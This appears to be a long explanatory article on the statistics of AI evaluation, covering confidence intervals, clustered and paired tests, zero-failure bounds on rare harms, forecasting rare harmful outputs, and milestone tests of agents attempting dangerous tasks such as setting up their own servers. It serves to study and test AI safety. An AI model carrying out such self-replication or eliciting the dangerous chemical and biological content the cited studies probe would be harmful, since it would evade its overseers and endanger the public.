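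According to NIST's *New Report*, a web summary of the work, the mixed models and simple averages gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy, but the mixed models gave narrower intervals. The usual standard error, which treats the questions as a random sample, was valid for generalized accuracy but larger than necessary for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly on the benchmark even though the evidence is too weak to say that they differ on similar questions. The mixed models' narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data, which evaluators can partly check.

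The mixed models also provided information that an average doesn't. The tested AI models scored about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, "Penguins in a Table" (word problems about small tables) and "Formal Fallacies" (judging whether arguments are valid). NIST explains that, compared with Formal Fallacies, their results on the table task varied less when the same question was repeated but more from one question to another. Extra runs would therefore help more on Formal Fallacies, while extra questions would help more on the table task. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry was especially hard for the models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

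### Questions that come in families

These formulas assume that questions are independent, but benchmark designers often write several questions about one passage or reword one harmful request many times. A model that fails one of these related questions is more likely to fail the others, so each extra one adds less information than an unrelated question would. The Ames firearms study had the same problem because each examiner gave several answers.

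Clustered standard errors correct for this. For each pair of questions from the same family, the tester multiplies the two scores' differences from the overall average, then adds the products to the variance. A product is positive when both scores are above average or both are below, so the interval widens when the system tends to get a family's questions right or wrong together. Miller applied the method to Anthropic models' scores on three benchmarks. The last column shows the number of independent questions that would give the same precision.

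| Benchmark | Questions | Families | Clustered standard error compared with the ordinary one | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 times | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 times | about 2,900 |
| MGSM (maths in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 times | about 700 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H, but its average score is less precise than that number suggests. This is because each passage has about 16 questions, and scores on questions about the same passage are strongly related.

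A tester who is still planning a test can use a shorter formula, the design effect, which Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies to safety benchmarks. If m is the average family size and ρ is the correlation between results in the same family, then:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. If 500 prompts come in families of 10 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the test is as precise as one with about 263 independent prompts. If 25 of the 500 prompts produced a harmful reply, this correction would widen the textbook interval from 3.1%–6.9% to 2.4%–7.6%. With ρ = 1, all prompts in a family would have the same outcome, and the effective sample size would be only 50.

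A tester has to estimate ρ from the results, and the estimate is poor when there are only a few families. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals from clustered standard errors were still too narrow on small tests. Only a Bayesian model that included the families had correct coverage at every test size. Kaur also warns against using the effective sample size in the exact interval, which requires a whole number of independent trials, and recommends modeling the correlation directly.

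### What counts as one trial?

Repeated answers to one prompt also form a family. One example comes from Claude 2, which Anthropic released in July 2023 and has since replaced. Gizmodo reported at the time that Anthropic had given the model 328 harmful prompts and judged its responses to four of them harmful. That is 1.2% of prompts, with an exact interval of 0.33% to 3.09%.

Kaur points out that Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted prompts rather than responses in its result. The share of harmful responses would be more relevant to users, but nobody can calculate it from the published figures. If Anthropic counted a prompt whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, there could be from 4 to 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total.

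Dividing the 4 prompts by the 1,640 responses and treating every response as independent would be the worst reading. It would give an exact interval of about 0.07% to 0.6%, with an upper limit one fifth of the correct one for prompts. The responses were clearly not independent, since the model went wrong in about half of its samples for one of the four prompts. Publishing the number of harmful responses for each prompt would have let readers calculate the rate per prompt or per response.

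Even so, Anthropic disclosed more than most developers do. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator, and no document included the correlation needed to interpret such a rate.

### Comparing two systems

Anthropic also said that Claude 2 was "2x better" than Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). That ratio is hard to assess without the failure counts. If both models were tested on the same 328 prompts, and the new one failed on 4 and the old one on 8, the difference could easily be due to chance, however much their failures overlapped.

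When two systems answer the same questions, a tester should compare them question by question. Here are invented results for 200 questions:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 120 | 30 |
| A wrong | 15 | 35 |

System A answers 75% of 200 questions correctly, and system B answers 67.5% of the same questions correctly. From those two percentages alone, the 95% interval for the difference is −1.3 to 16.3 points, which includes zero. If the tester also knows which questions each system got right, the interval narrows to 1.0 to 14.0 points. McNemar's test uses only the 45 questions that one system got right and the other got wrong, because the 155 on which they agree don't help show which is better. System A was right on 30 of the 45 and system B on 15. If the systems were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

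Pairing helps because the same questions tend to be hard for both systems, and taking the difference between their scores on each question removes this shared variation. Miller notes that this gain requires no extra questions. Statisticians disagree about the best interval for small paired tests. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method, but Arawjo's simulations found that Bonett and Price's adjusted version of a textbook formula was more reliable in the worst cases and much faster to compute.

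Counting benchmark wins is a poor way to compare two models because it ignores how precise each score is. In an invented example by Miller, one model leads by 2.5 points on a maths benchmark and trails by 3.1 and 2.7 points on two others. Only the 2.5-point lead is statistically significant, because the maths benchmark has 5,000 independent questions while the others are small or clustered.

### How many questions does a comparison need?

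Testers can work out in advance whether a comparison is worth running. Power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. For a power of 80% and a 5% risk of declaring a difference between equal systems, the required number of questions in a paired test is approximately:

n = 7.85 × V / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference the tester wants to detect, and V is the variance across questions of the difference between the two systems' scores. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve. Halving δ quadruples the number of questions needed.

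If difficulty is spread evenly, as Miller assumes, the correlation between the systems is 0.5 and the answers involve no randomness, then V is 1/12. Detecting a 3-point difference then takes about 727 questions. (Miller gives 969 because he uses 1/9 for V, but his assumptions give 1/12.) With one random answer per question, V rises to 5/12 and the number of questions needed rises to about 3,630. On a test of 198 questions, taking ten answers per question from each system instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to about 7.

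Harmful responses are rarer, which makes comparisons harder. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,670 prompts for each model. A test with AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, would detect this fall only 23% of the time. A non-significant result therefore doesn't show that two versions are equally safe, and an equivalence test is needed to show that.

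In the cyber-range example, if the two models' true success rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 40 runs per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text) per run, so cost may be the main reason it stopped at ten.

### Comparing many models

Leaderboards compare many models, usually without any statistics. Arawjo cites a survey in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any. A 5% risk of finding a false difference is tolerable for one comparison, but comparing every pair of nine models takes 36 comparisons. If the models were all equally good and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false difference would be 84%. Comparisons that share models and questions aren't independent, so the true figure is lower, but still far above 5%.

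Holm's method corrects for this by sorting the comparisons from strongest to weakest evidence. The strongest has to meet a threshold of 5%/36, the next 5%/35, and so on until one fails. That comparison and all weaker ones then count as not significant. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) applied the method to the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o. Each would have passed an ordinary 5% test on its own.

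Chandrahas had only the total scores and couldn't pair the answers. A paired analysis might show that some of those gaps are statistically significant. Simple corrections can also be too strict when the comparisons are closely related. Arawjo recommends methods that account for the relationship.

Choosing the system with the highest score also tends to overstate its accuracy, because that score is likely to be partly luck. Arawjo describes a developer who tries eight models with five prompts each on 30 test questions. If all 40 combinations had a true accuracy of 70% and their results were independent, the best would typically get 26 of the 30 right, or 87%. Testing them all on the same questions would reduce this effect but not remove it. The developer can get an unbiased figure by retesting the winner on questions that weren't used to choose it.

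## What does a test with no failures prove about rare harms?

After a test with no failures, the usual standard error is zero, so it isn't a useful measure of uncertainty. Testers can instead calculate the highest true failure rate that could plausibly have produced no failures.

Suppose a system fails in a share p of cases and the trials are independent. It gets through one trial without failing with probability 1 − p, and through n trials with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

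(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 100 trials with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 2.95%. For n such trials, the bound p satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

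This bound is one-sided, like PCAST's. The upper limit of the exact two-sided interval after a clean result is a little higher, about 3.7/n.

| Error rate to exclude | Clean trials needed at 95% confidence | Clean trials needed at 99% confidence | Expected failures in ten million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 1,000 |

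By current standards, 29,956 trials is a very large safety test. But a system that passes it could still have an error rate just under 1 in 10,000, and would then fail about 1,000 times in 10 million uses. To keep the expected number of failures below one, testers would have to show that the rate is below 1 in 10 million, which takes about 30 million trials without a failure. At any scale, they need about three times as many trials as there will be uses, which is rarely possible for a popular product.

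Excluding a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials if none fail, but about 4,740 if one does. Testers should choose the number of trials in advance, because someone who keeps extending the test until the bound is low enough will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

### How much should a clean result change someone's mind?

Kaur instead starts from a given harm rate p and calculates how often a system with that rate would pass a test of n trials. She calls this the false-certification probability, and it equals (1 − p)^n.

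| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The 520-prompt column matches the size of AdvBench, and 2,100 is the size of the largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed. A system that gives a harmful reply once in 1,000 prompts would pass a test the size of AdvBench 59.4% of the time. The share of passing systems that have that harm rate may differ from 59.4%, because it also depends on how common such systems were before the test, just as the share of alarms that are correct depends on the base rate.

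To measure how far a clean result should shift someone's beliefs, Kaur compares two possible harm rates, a higher one p and a lower one rp. She usually sets r to 0.5, so the lower rate is half the higher one. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower rate:

likelihood ratio = ((1 − p) / (1 − rp))^n

A test with no failures gives less information about rare harms than about common ones. A test of 520 prompts has a 59.4% chance of producing no failures if the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, and a 77.1% chance if it is 1 in 2,000. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely should therefore lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 44% after seeing no failures. If the two rates were 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same result would lower that probability from 50% to about 7%.

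Suppose an evaluator wants a clean result to cut the odds on the higher rate to a fraction τ of what they were. The number of trials needed is approximately −ln τ / (p(1 − r)). If the evaluator can afford at most N trials, the formula can be solved for the harm rate instead:

lowest rate that the test can address ≈ −ln τ / (N(1 − r))

Kaur states as theorems that for harm rates above this boundary, some feasible number of trials without a failure meets the evaluator's standard, but for rates below it no feasible number does, however varied the prompts are. With 100,000 trials and a standard of halving the odds, the boundary is about 1 in 72,000.

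The limit of 100,000 is an assumption about cost, and it won't suit every test. A developer could probably run more short questions than that with automatic scoring. For AISI's cyber ranges, with ten attempts per model, the boundary is a success rate of about 13%. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular harm is too rare to test for, because nobody has good estimates of how often the most catastrophic harms occur. If a harm is that rare, she argues, evaluators should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence.

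Her table of claims gives the number of clean trials that each claim requires, again with r = 0.5.

| Claim | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harm rate is below some stated bound | any number | any number | any number | any number |
| Odds on the higher rate fall 2-fold | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| False certification is below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
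| Odds fall 10-fold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall 100-fold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |
| Feasible with 100,000 trials? | yes | yes | yes | no |

A developer can always use the first row, because any test without failures gives an upper bound on the harm rate, though a small test gives a weak one. A developer that ran AdvBench without a failure could claim a harm rate below 1 in 174. If the harm might occur once in 10,000 prompts, Kaur wants the developer to publish that bound instead of just reporting that it saw no harmful outputs.

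Which row to use depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the evaluator starts with even odds that the model is unsafe, those odds have to fall 100-fold before release is worthwhile. The sample sizes also assume that each rate is compared with half that rate. If the alternative is a system that never fails, the sample sizes fall by about half, so an evaluator has to explain which two rates they are comparing and why.

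Kaur finds that, with 520 prompts and possible harm rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, a clean result is 1.4 times as strong as a single failure on a logarithmic scale. This is easy to misread, because both results favour the lower rate. A system with the higher rate would fail about five times in 520 prompts. For rarer harms, a single failure favours the higher rate and is stronger evidence than a clean result. With rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, one failure multiplies the odds on the higher rate by 1.54, while a clean result divides them by 1.30. As the rates get smaller still, one failure comes closer to doubling the odds, while a clean result hardly changes them.

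### What these calculations assume

The calculations treat the trials as approximately independent. When prompts are related instead, a bad system is more likely to pass. If 520 prompts were 52 requests, each worded ten ways with the same outcome, the upper bound after a test with no failures would be 5.6% instead of 0.57%.

Testers can get independent trials by defining a distribution of prompts and drawing from it at random. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for this. The tester describes scenarios as a graph that links related questions or concepts, and the program turns random pieces of the graph into prompts. The resulting confidence interval applies only to prompts that the graph can produce, which may differ from those of real users.

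Kaur also assumes a fixed scoring rule, because the harm rate depends on what the judge counts as harm. A stricter judge who also counts borderline replies will find more failures in the same system, which may lift the rate above the boundary. A test with no failures would then be stronger evidence, but only about borderline and harmful replies together, and the bound would still be 3/n. To claim a lower rate for harmful replies alone, the tester would also need to know what share of flagged replies are harmful.

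### Can testing alone show ultra-low failure rates?

Engineers of safety-critical software faced this problem decades ago. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a common requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this requirement at 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

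Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve this problem. In one command and control system, engineers had to increase the total testing time almost twelvefold to make the average time between failures 3.7 times as long. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the system less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

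They also gave a Bayesian version of the argument, in which an observer starts with beliefs about the failure rate and updates them after the test. Suppose failures happen at random at a constant rate. The observer describes their beliefs about that rate with a gamma distribution, a family of curves with two parameters, a and b. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that the next t hours will also be free of failures is:

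((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

An observer with no prior information can set a = 1 and b = 0. The probability of another t hours without a failure, after t₀ hours without one, is then t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, this observer should put the chance of another 1,000 at 50%. For a 50% chance of a billion more hours, the test would have to run for a billion hours without a failure.

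Stronger prior beliefs shorten the test needed, but the conclusion may then depend almost entirely on those beliefs. With a = 1, the median time to the next failure is b + t₀. To reach a median of one million hours after a 1,000-hour test, the observer must start with b = 999,000, which means they already believed the median was 999,000 hours and the test raised it by only 0.1%.

Littlewood and Strigini accept prior evidence in principle, but they doubt that anyone can justify a prior that strong for complex software. The development method's record could provide some evidence. But if a method has succeeded ten times out of ten, an observer who started with no opinion about it should expect only an 11 in 12 chance of success next time. The record is also relevant only if the new product resembles the old ones, and software engineers had no accepted measure of similarity. AI developers who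 argue from the safety record of earlier models face the same difficulty.

Another source of evidence is redundancy, where separate teams write versions of the same program so that one can work when another fails. In experiments, this helped much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently, partly because some inputs are hard for all of them. Mathematical proofs can rule out some faults, but they apply to a formal description of the software, which may not match the real product or its surroundings. Combining several kinds of evidence allows somewhat stronger claims, though in their view these are still far weaker than a claim of a billion hours.

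Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, denied that their argument set a fixed limit on how low a failure probability can be shown to be, though some later writers had read it as setting one at about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. They said the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the testing budget. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but in those tests, doubts about the simulator and the program that checks the outputs matter more than the number of trials. If there is a 1% chance that the checker can't recognise a certain failure, more failure-free trials won't remove that doubt.

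They also pointed out that good engineering practice is mainly evidence that software has no faults at all, which can support confidence in very long operation. This argument is hard to make for language models. Chaudhary and colleagues consider some failures inevitable because the range of possible inputs is so large.

An assessor can use prior evidence more cautiously by stating only the beliefs that the evidence supports. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculate the worst result given by any prior that fits those beliefs.

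Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and has no view on how the other 10% is spread over higher rates. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the formula gives at least an 88% chance that the next 10,000 uses will also be free of failures. The 88% comes from the worst-case prior, which puts the remaining 10% at a failure rate of about 1 in 12,000. A much higher rate would probably have caused a failure during the test, and a much lower rate would be less likely to cause a failure afterwards.

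A Bayesian who started by treating all failure rates as equally likely would get only 50% from the same test. The assessor's prior would have guaranteed 81% without any testing, so most of the 88% comes from the prior. If the assessor were only 50% sure, the figure would be 75%. Anyone relying on the 88% therefore needs to know what the 90% was based on. Salako and Muhammad also warn that the most cautious prior for one claim may not be the most cautious for another, and that even slight correlation between trials can change the result significantly.

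### Forecasting failures from near misses

A pass-or-fail score doesn't record how close the system came to failing, and it gives trials in which failure was never likely the same weight as the others. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes two common ways to do better. In importance sampling, testers draw more of the inputs that are likely to cause failures, then reweight the results to match normal use. In extrapolation, they estimate the rate of rare failures from a pattern in more common results.

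Concentrating on risky inputs can greatly reduce the testing needed if the tester knows where the risk lies. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) describes a small safety monitor that can go wrong only when its input is 50 or more, which happens in 0.57% of cases. Their tool proves from the program's code that smaller inputs are safe and then samples only the rest, where each trial is about 176 times as informative. A black-box tester can't do the first step. At present, no one else can do it for a large language model either, because, according to Chaudhary and colleagues, methods that analyse a network's internals don't scale to modern models.

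Extrapolation doesn't need such a proof. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to that query shows the harmful behaviour. A query that the model nearly always refuses may still produce a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts. Their method has five steps:

1. Take m queries from the same source as the queries expected in real use, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each one. Testers can sample many replies, or, for one specific harmful text, calculate its probability from the model's word probabilities if they have access to them.
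2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Keep the ten highest scores. About i/m of all queries score at least as high as the one in place i.
4. Plot the logarithm of that share against the score, and fit a straight line through the ten points.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in real use. Convert the score at that point back into a probability, which is the forecast for the most dangerous of the n queries.

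The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the highest values approach a Gumbel distribution, in which the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line as the score rises. For the original probabilities p, this means that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies ln p by the same factor.

Suppose the top 1 in 100 queries have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million, and the top 1 in 1,000 have one of at least 1 in 100,000. The natural logarithm of this minimum probability rises from −13.8 to −11.5, which is the same as multiplying it by 5/6. The method multiplies it by 5/6 again for each further tenfold increase in rarity.

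| Queries in real use | Forecast for the most dangerous query |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | harmful in 1 reply in 15,000 |
| 100,000 | harmful in 1 reply in 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | harmful in 1 reply in 780 |

A tester who sampled one reply to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen no failures and learned nothing about this trend.

Jones and colleagues had a model write queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and the base models behind them. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores rather than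 only the ten highest.

These results are useful, but the forecasts can be far off. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% figure cover the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A developer who relied on one forecast could badly underestimate the danger, and the method doesn't yet give a confidence interval.

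Most of these forecasts were of the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword anywhere in each reply. Their forecasts of whether at least one query would produce the keyword in more than half of its replies were correct 75% of the time.

The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the model. The line depends on only ten scores, which vary from one test set to another, and a small test set may not reach the part of the distribution where the straight line holds. The researchers checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, so a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would go well beyond the range they tested.

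Black-box testers also face a practical problem, because the score requires a probability above zero and a query with no harmful replies in 100 samples gives an estimate of zero. For some substances, the researchers had to take 500 samples per query because fewer than ten queries had produced any harmful reply. If no sample is harmful, testers have no points to draw the line through.

Later work applies extreme value theory to more varied prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 30% of a set of 7,725 queries (309 harmful requests in 25 wordings each) to forecast the worst risk in the other 70%. If the researchers assigned each wording to a part separately, nearly every request had versions in both parts, which is an easier test than forecasting the response to new requests. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* fine-tunes the model itself to make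 forecasts of its extreme risks more accurate.

### Splitting a long task into milestones

Some dangerous tasks, such as an AI agent setting up its own servers, take many steps, and the agent may almost never complete all of them. Phuong and colleagues (2024) divided such tasks into ordered milestones and ran the agent several times from a prepared state at the start of each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what it proves if all those runs fail.

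In their example, two early Gemini models each failed all ten attempts at each of a task's four milestones. If a model's success rate is the same at every milestone, its 40 failures exclude a rate above 8.8% at 97.5% confidence. A model with that rate would pass all four in a row with probability 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600. (Unequal rates that fit the results equally well would give a lower probability.) Forty failed attempts at the whole task would exclude only completion rates above 8.8%, so splitting the task lowers the bound by a factor of about 1,500.

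But a real agent may try many times, and its chance of finishing then depends on how much progress a failure erases. Suppose it makes B attempts at individual milestones, each with success rate p. If every failure sends it back to the start, it needs four successes in a row. Such a run can end at any of B − 3 attempts, so the chance of finishing is at most (B − 3)p⁴. If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, it needs only four successes in total, and the chance is roughly (Bp)⁴/24 while Bp is small.

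From the same 40 failures, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues can therefore guarantee a completion risk of at most 1% for up to 169 attempts if each failure erases all progress, but for only up to 10 if the agent keeps its progress. A computer-assisted proof extends the 169 to 185. At 100 attempts, the highest risk compatible with the test is below 0.6% if progress is erased and about 98% if it is kept. Many real tasks are probably closer to the second case, since a hacker who loses a connection may still have the passwords they already stole.

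The number of test runs needed changes just as much. To guarantee a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts at a four-milestone task, testers need about 1,200 failed test runs if every failure erases all progress, and about 16 million if progress is kept.

The guarantee also requires that the agent never has a better chance at a milestone in real use than it had from the prepared state, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, and the milestone tests don't check it. The assumption fails if the agent learns from earlier attempts, or reaches a milestone in a better position than the testers gave it. The agent must also be unable to skip a milestone or take another route. The paper cites Højmark and colleagues (2024), who found that milestone methods can underestimate how often agents complete whole tasks.

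Multiplying the success rates for separate milestones would be especially misleading if the successes shared a cause. Suppose that in 8.8% of its campaigns, an agent finds a trick that gets it through all four milestones. Separate tests would show a success rate of 8.8% at each milestone, and multiplying them would give 1 in 16,600, but the agent would complete the task in 8.8% of campaigns. Forty attempts at the whole task would have a 97.5% chance of producing at least one success, so testers who use milestones should also run some complete attempts.

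## Do the test cases represent real use?

A confidence bound applies only to cases from the same mix as the test cases. Suppose inputs fall into different kinds, and the system's error rate on one kind is h. If that kind makes up a share q of the test distribution, the test estimates the sum of qh over all kinds. In real use the kind has a different share, p, so the real error rate is the sum of ph.

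The two sums can differ greatly. Kaur proves this with a system that always fails on one kind of input and never on any other. Suppose that kind of input makes up one in a million test inputs but 99% of real ones. The system would almost certainly pass a test of 520 prompts and then fail 99% of the time in real use. A test with no failures therefore puts no upper limit on the real error rate unless the tester assumes some link between the test and real distributions.

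One such assumption is that no kind of input is more than c times as common in real use as in the test. The real error rate is then at most c times the rate under test conditions. If c is 10 and a run of 520 independent prompts produces no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.57% under test conditions and 5.7% in real use. But no value of c is large enough if real users send even one kind of input that the test could never include.

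### Reweighting the same results

A bank might test an assistant on 1,000 invented customer questions and then want to use it on a phone line that mostly handles disputed payments. Testers who know the mix of questions in real use can often correct for the difference.

| Type of question | Test questions | Errors | Error rate | Share of test | Share on the phone line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account settings | 900 | 9 | 1% | 90% | 40% |
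| Disputed payments | 100 | 20 | 20% | 10% | 60% |

The error rate in the test is 2.9%. On the phone line it would be 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 20%, or 12.4%, which is more than four times as high, even though the assistant's answers are the same. The new figure is also less precise, because 100 questions now get 60% of the weight. The standard 95% interval widens from 1.9%–3.9% to 7.7%–17.1%.

Reweighting the test results works only if the error rate within each group is the same in the test as in real use. If bank staff wrote the questions about disputed payments, they probably worded them more clearly than an upset customer would, and no choice of weights corrects for that. The bank also has to know each group's share of real calls, which usually means looking at call records.

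Reweighting can't correct for a group with no test cases, since there is no error rate to weight. Suppose a fifth of real inquiries include a photographed document, but none of the test cases did. If the error rate on the other inquiries is 2.9%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 2.3%, if the system gets every inquiry with a photograph right, to 22.3%, if it gets them all wrong. Testing thousands more inquiries without photographs would hardly narrow that range.

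Such gaps are probably common in AI benchmarks. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 17.1% used any random sampling from a defined set of tasks, while 39.3% relied at least partly on readily available data. One example of the latter is reusing AIME, a maths exam that students take without calculators. Its questions therefore use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score wouldn't predict how a model handles larger numbers.

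### How far are safety benchmarks from real prompts?

Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, another widely used safety benchmark, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. She measured the distance between the test prompts and the real ones in two ways. One method compared the words in the prompts, giving more weight to rare words. The other used a neural network to turn each prompt into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning.

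On average, the benchmark prompts were less than a third as similar to the real queries (0.057 by the first method and 0.055 by the second) as they were to one another (0.18 and 0.19). On a separate measure of distance, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the real queries (0.014 to 0.020), so a tester can't assume that the two together represent real use.

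These figures show that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, but their designers never meant them to. Most people don't ask a chatbot for help with a crime, and claims about catastrophic risk concern the few who do. A benchmark could differ greatly from ordinary conversations and still resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack prompts that would show whether the existing benchmarks do, and she thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

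Text similarity is also only an indirect guide to error rates. A model may refuse two very different requests equally reliably, or refuse a request in English and comply with the same request in another language. To use prompts' distance from the benchmark in a safety argument, a tester would have to show that the failure rate rises or falls with that distance.

### What would a test of "reasoning" have to show?

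Even if the test questions matched users' questions exactly, a developer might describe the score too broadly. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest asking what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match. They distinguish a criterion, which testers can measure directly, from a construct, which testers can't measure directly. Accuracy on the questions in an algebra textbook is a criterion, while "reasoning" is a construct.

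*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind that policy brief, describes a hypothetical system that accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The researchers consider it reasonable to infer that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. But the claim that it has reached human-expert-level mathematical reasoning needs much stronger evidence, because the contest reveals little about common sense, adaptability or awareness of one's own thinking. The paper lists five kinds of validity to check.

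| Kind of validity | Question about the Olympiad score |
|---|---|
| Content | Do the problems cover everything that counts as reasoning? |
| Criterion | Does the score predict results on an accepted outside measure, such as tests of common-sense reasoning? |
| Construct | Does the score reflect all parts of reasoning, and only reasoning? |
| External | Does the system do as well on textbook problems in other formats? |
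| Consequential | Does chasing the score lead developers to neglect other important skills? |

Testers can partly check construct validity with statistics. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses mathematical reasoning as its example. Several benchmarks are meant to measure it, including MATH, FrontierMath and AIME 2024, so models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others (convergent validity). Scores on these benchmarks should also be less closely related to scores for different abilities (discriminant validity). If maths scores were just as closely related to scores on a history quiz, all the tests might be measuring something more general, such as the size of the model.

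Adding more questions of the same type can't establish what a test measures. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, considers a model that does well on legal questions that come with the relevant text. This result is equally consistent with "general legal reasoning" and with "answering legal questions when someone supplies the text". The two descriptions predict different results only on other tasks, such as finding current law and writing a memo with citations. Testers therefore have to vary the features of the tasks that might matter.

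Reynolds also warns against combining results from separate studies. Suppose one study finds that a model gets 5% of exam questions wrong, and another finds that lawyers catch 80% of the mistakes in AI-written memos. Multiplying 5% by the 20% that lawyers miss suggests that 1% of memos will reach clients with a mistake. But the 5% was measured on exam answers, and memos may contain more mistakes, or mistakes that are harder to spot, so the 1% can be wrong even if both studies are right. Reynolds cites a real case in which companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented or false statements) because of how they had built them. Researchers later found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

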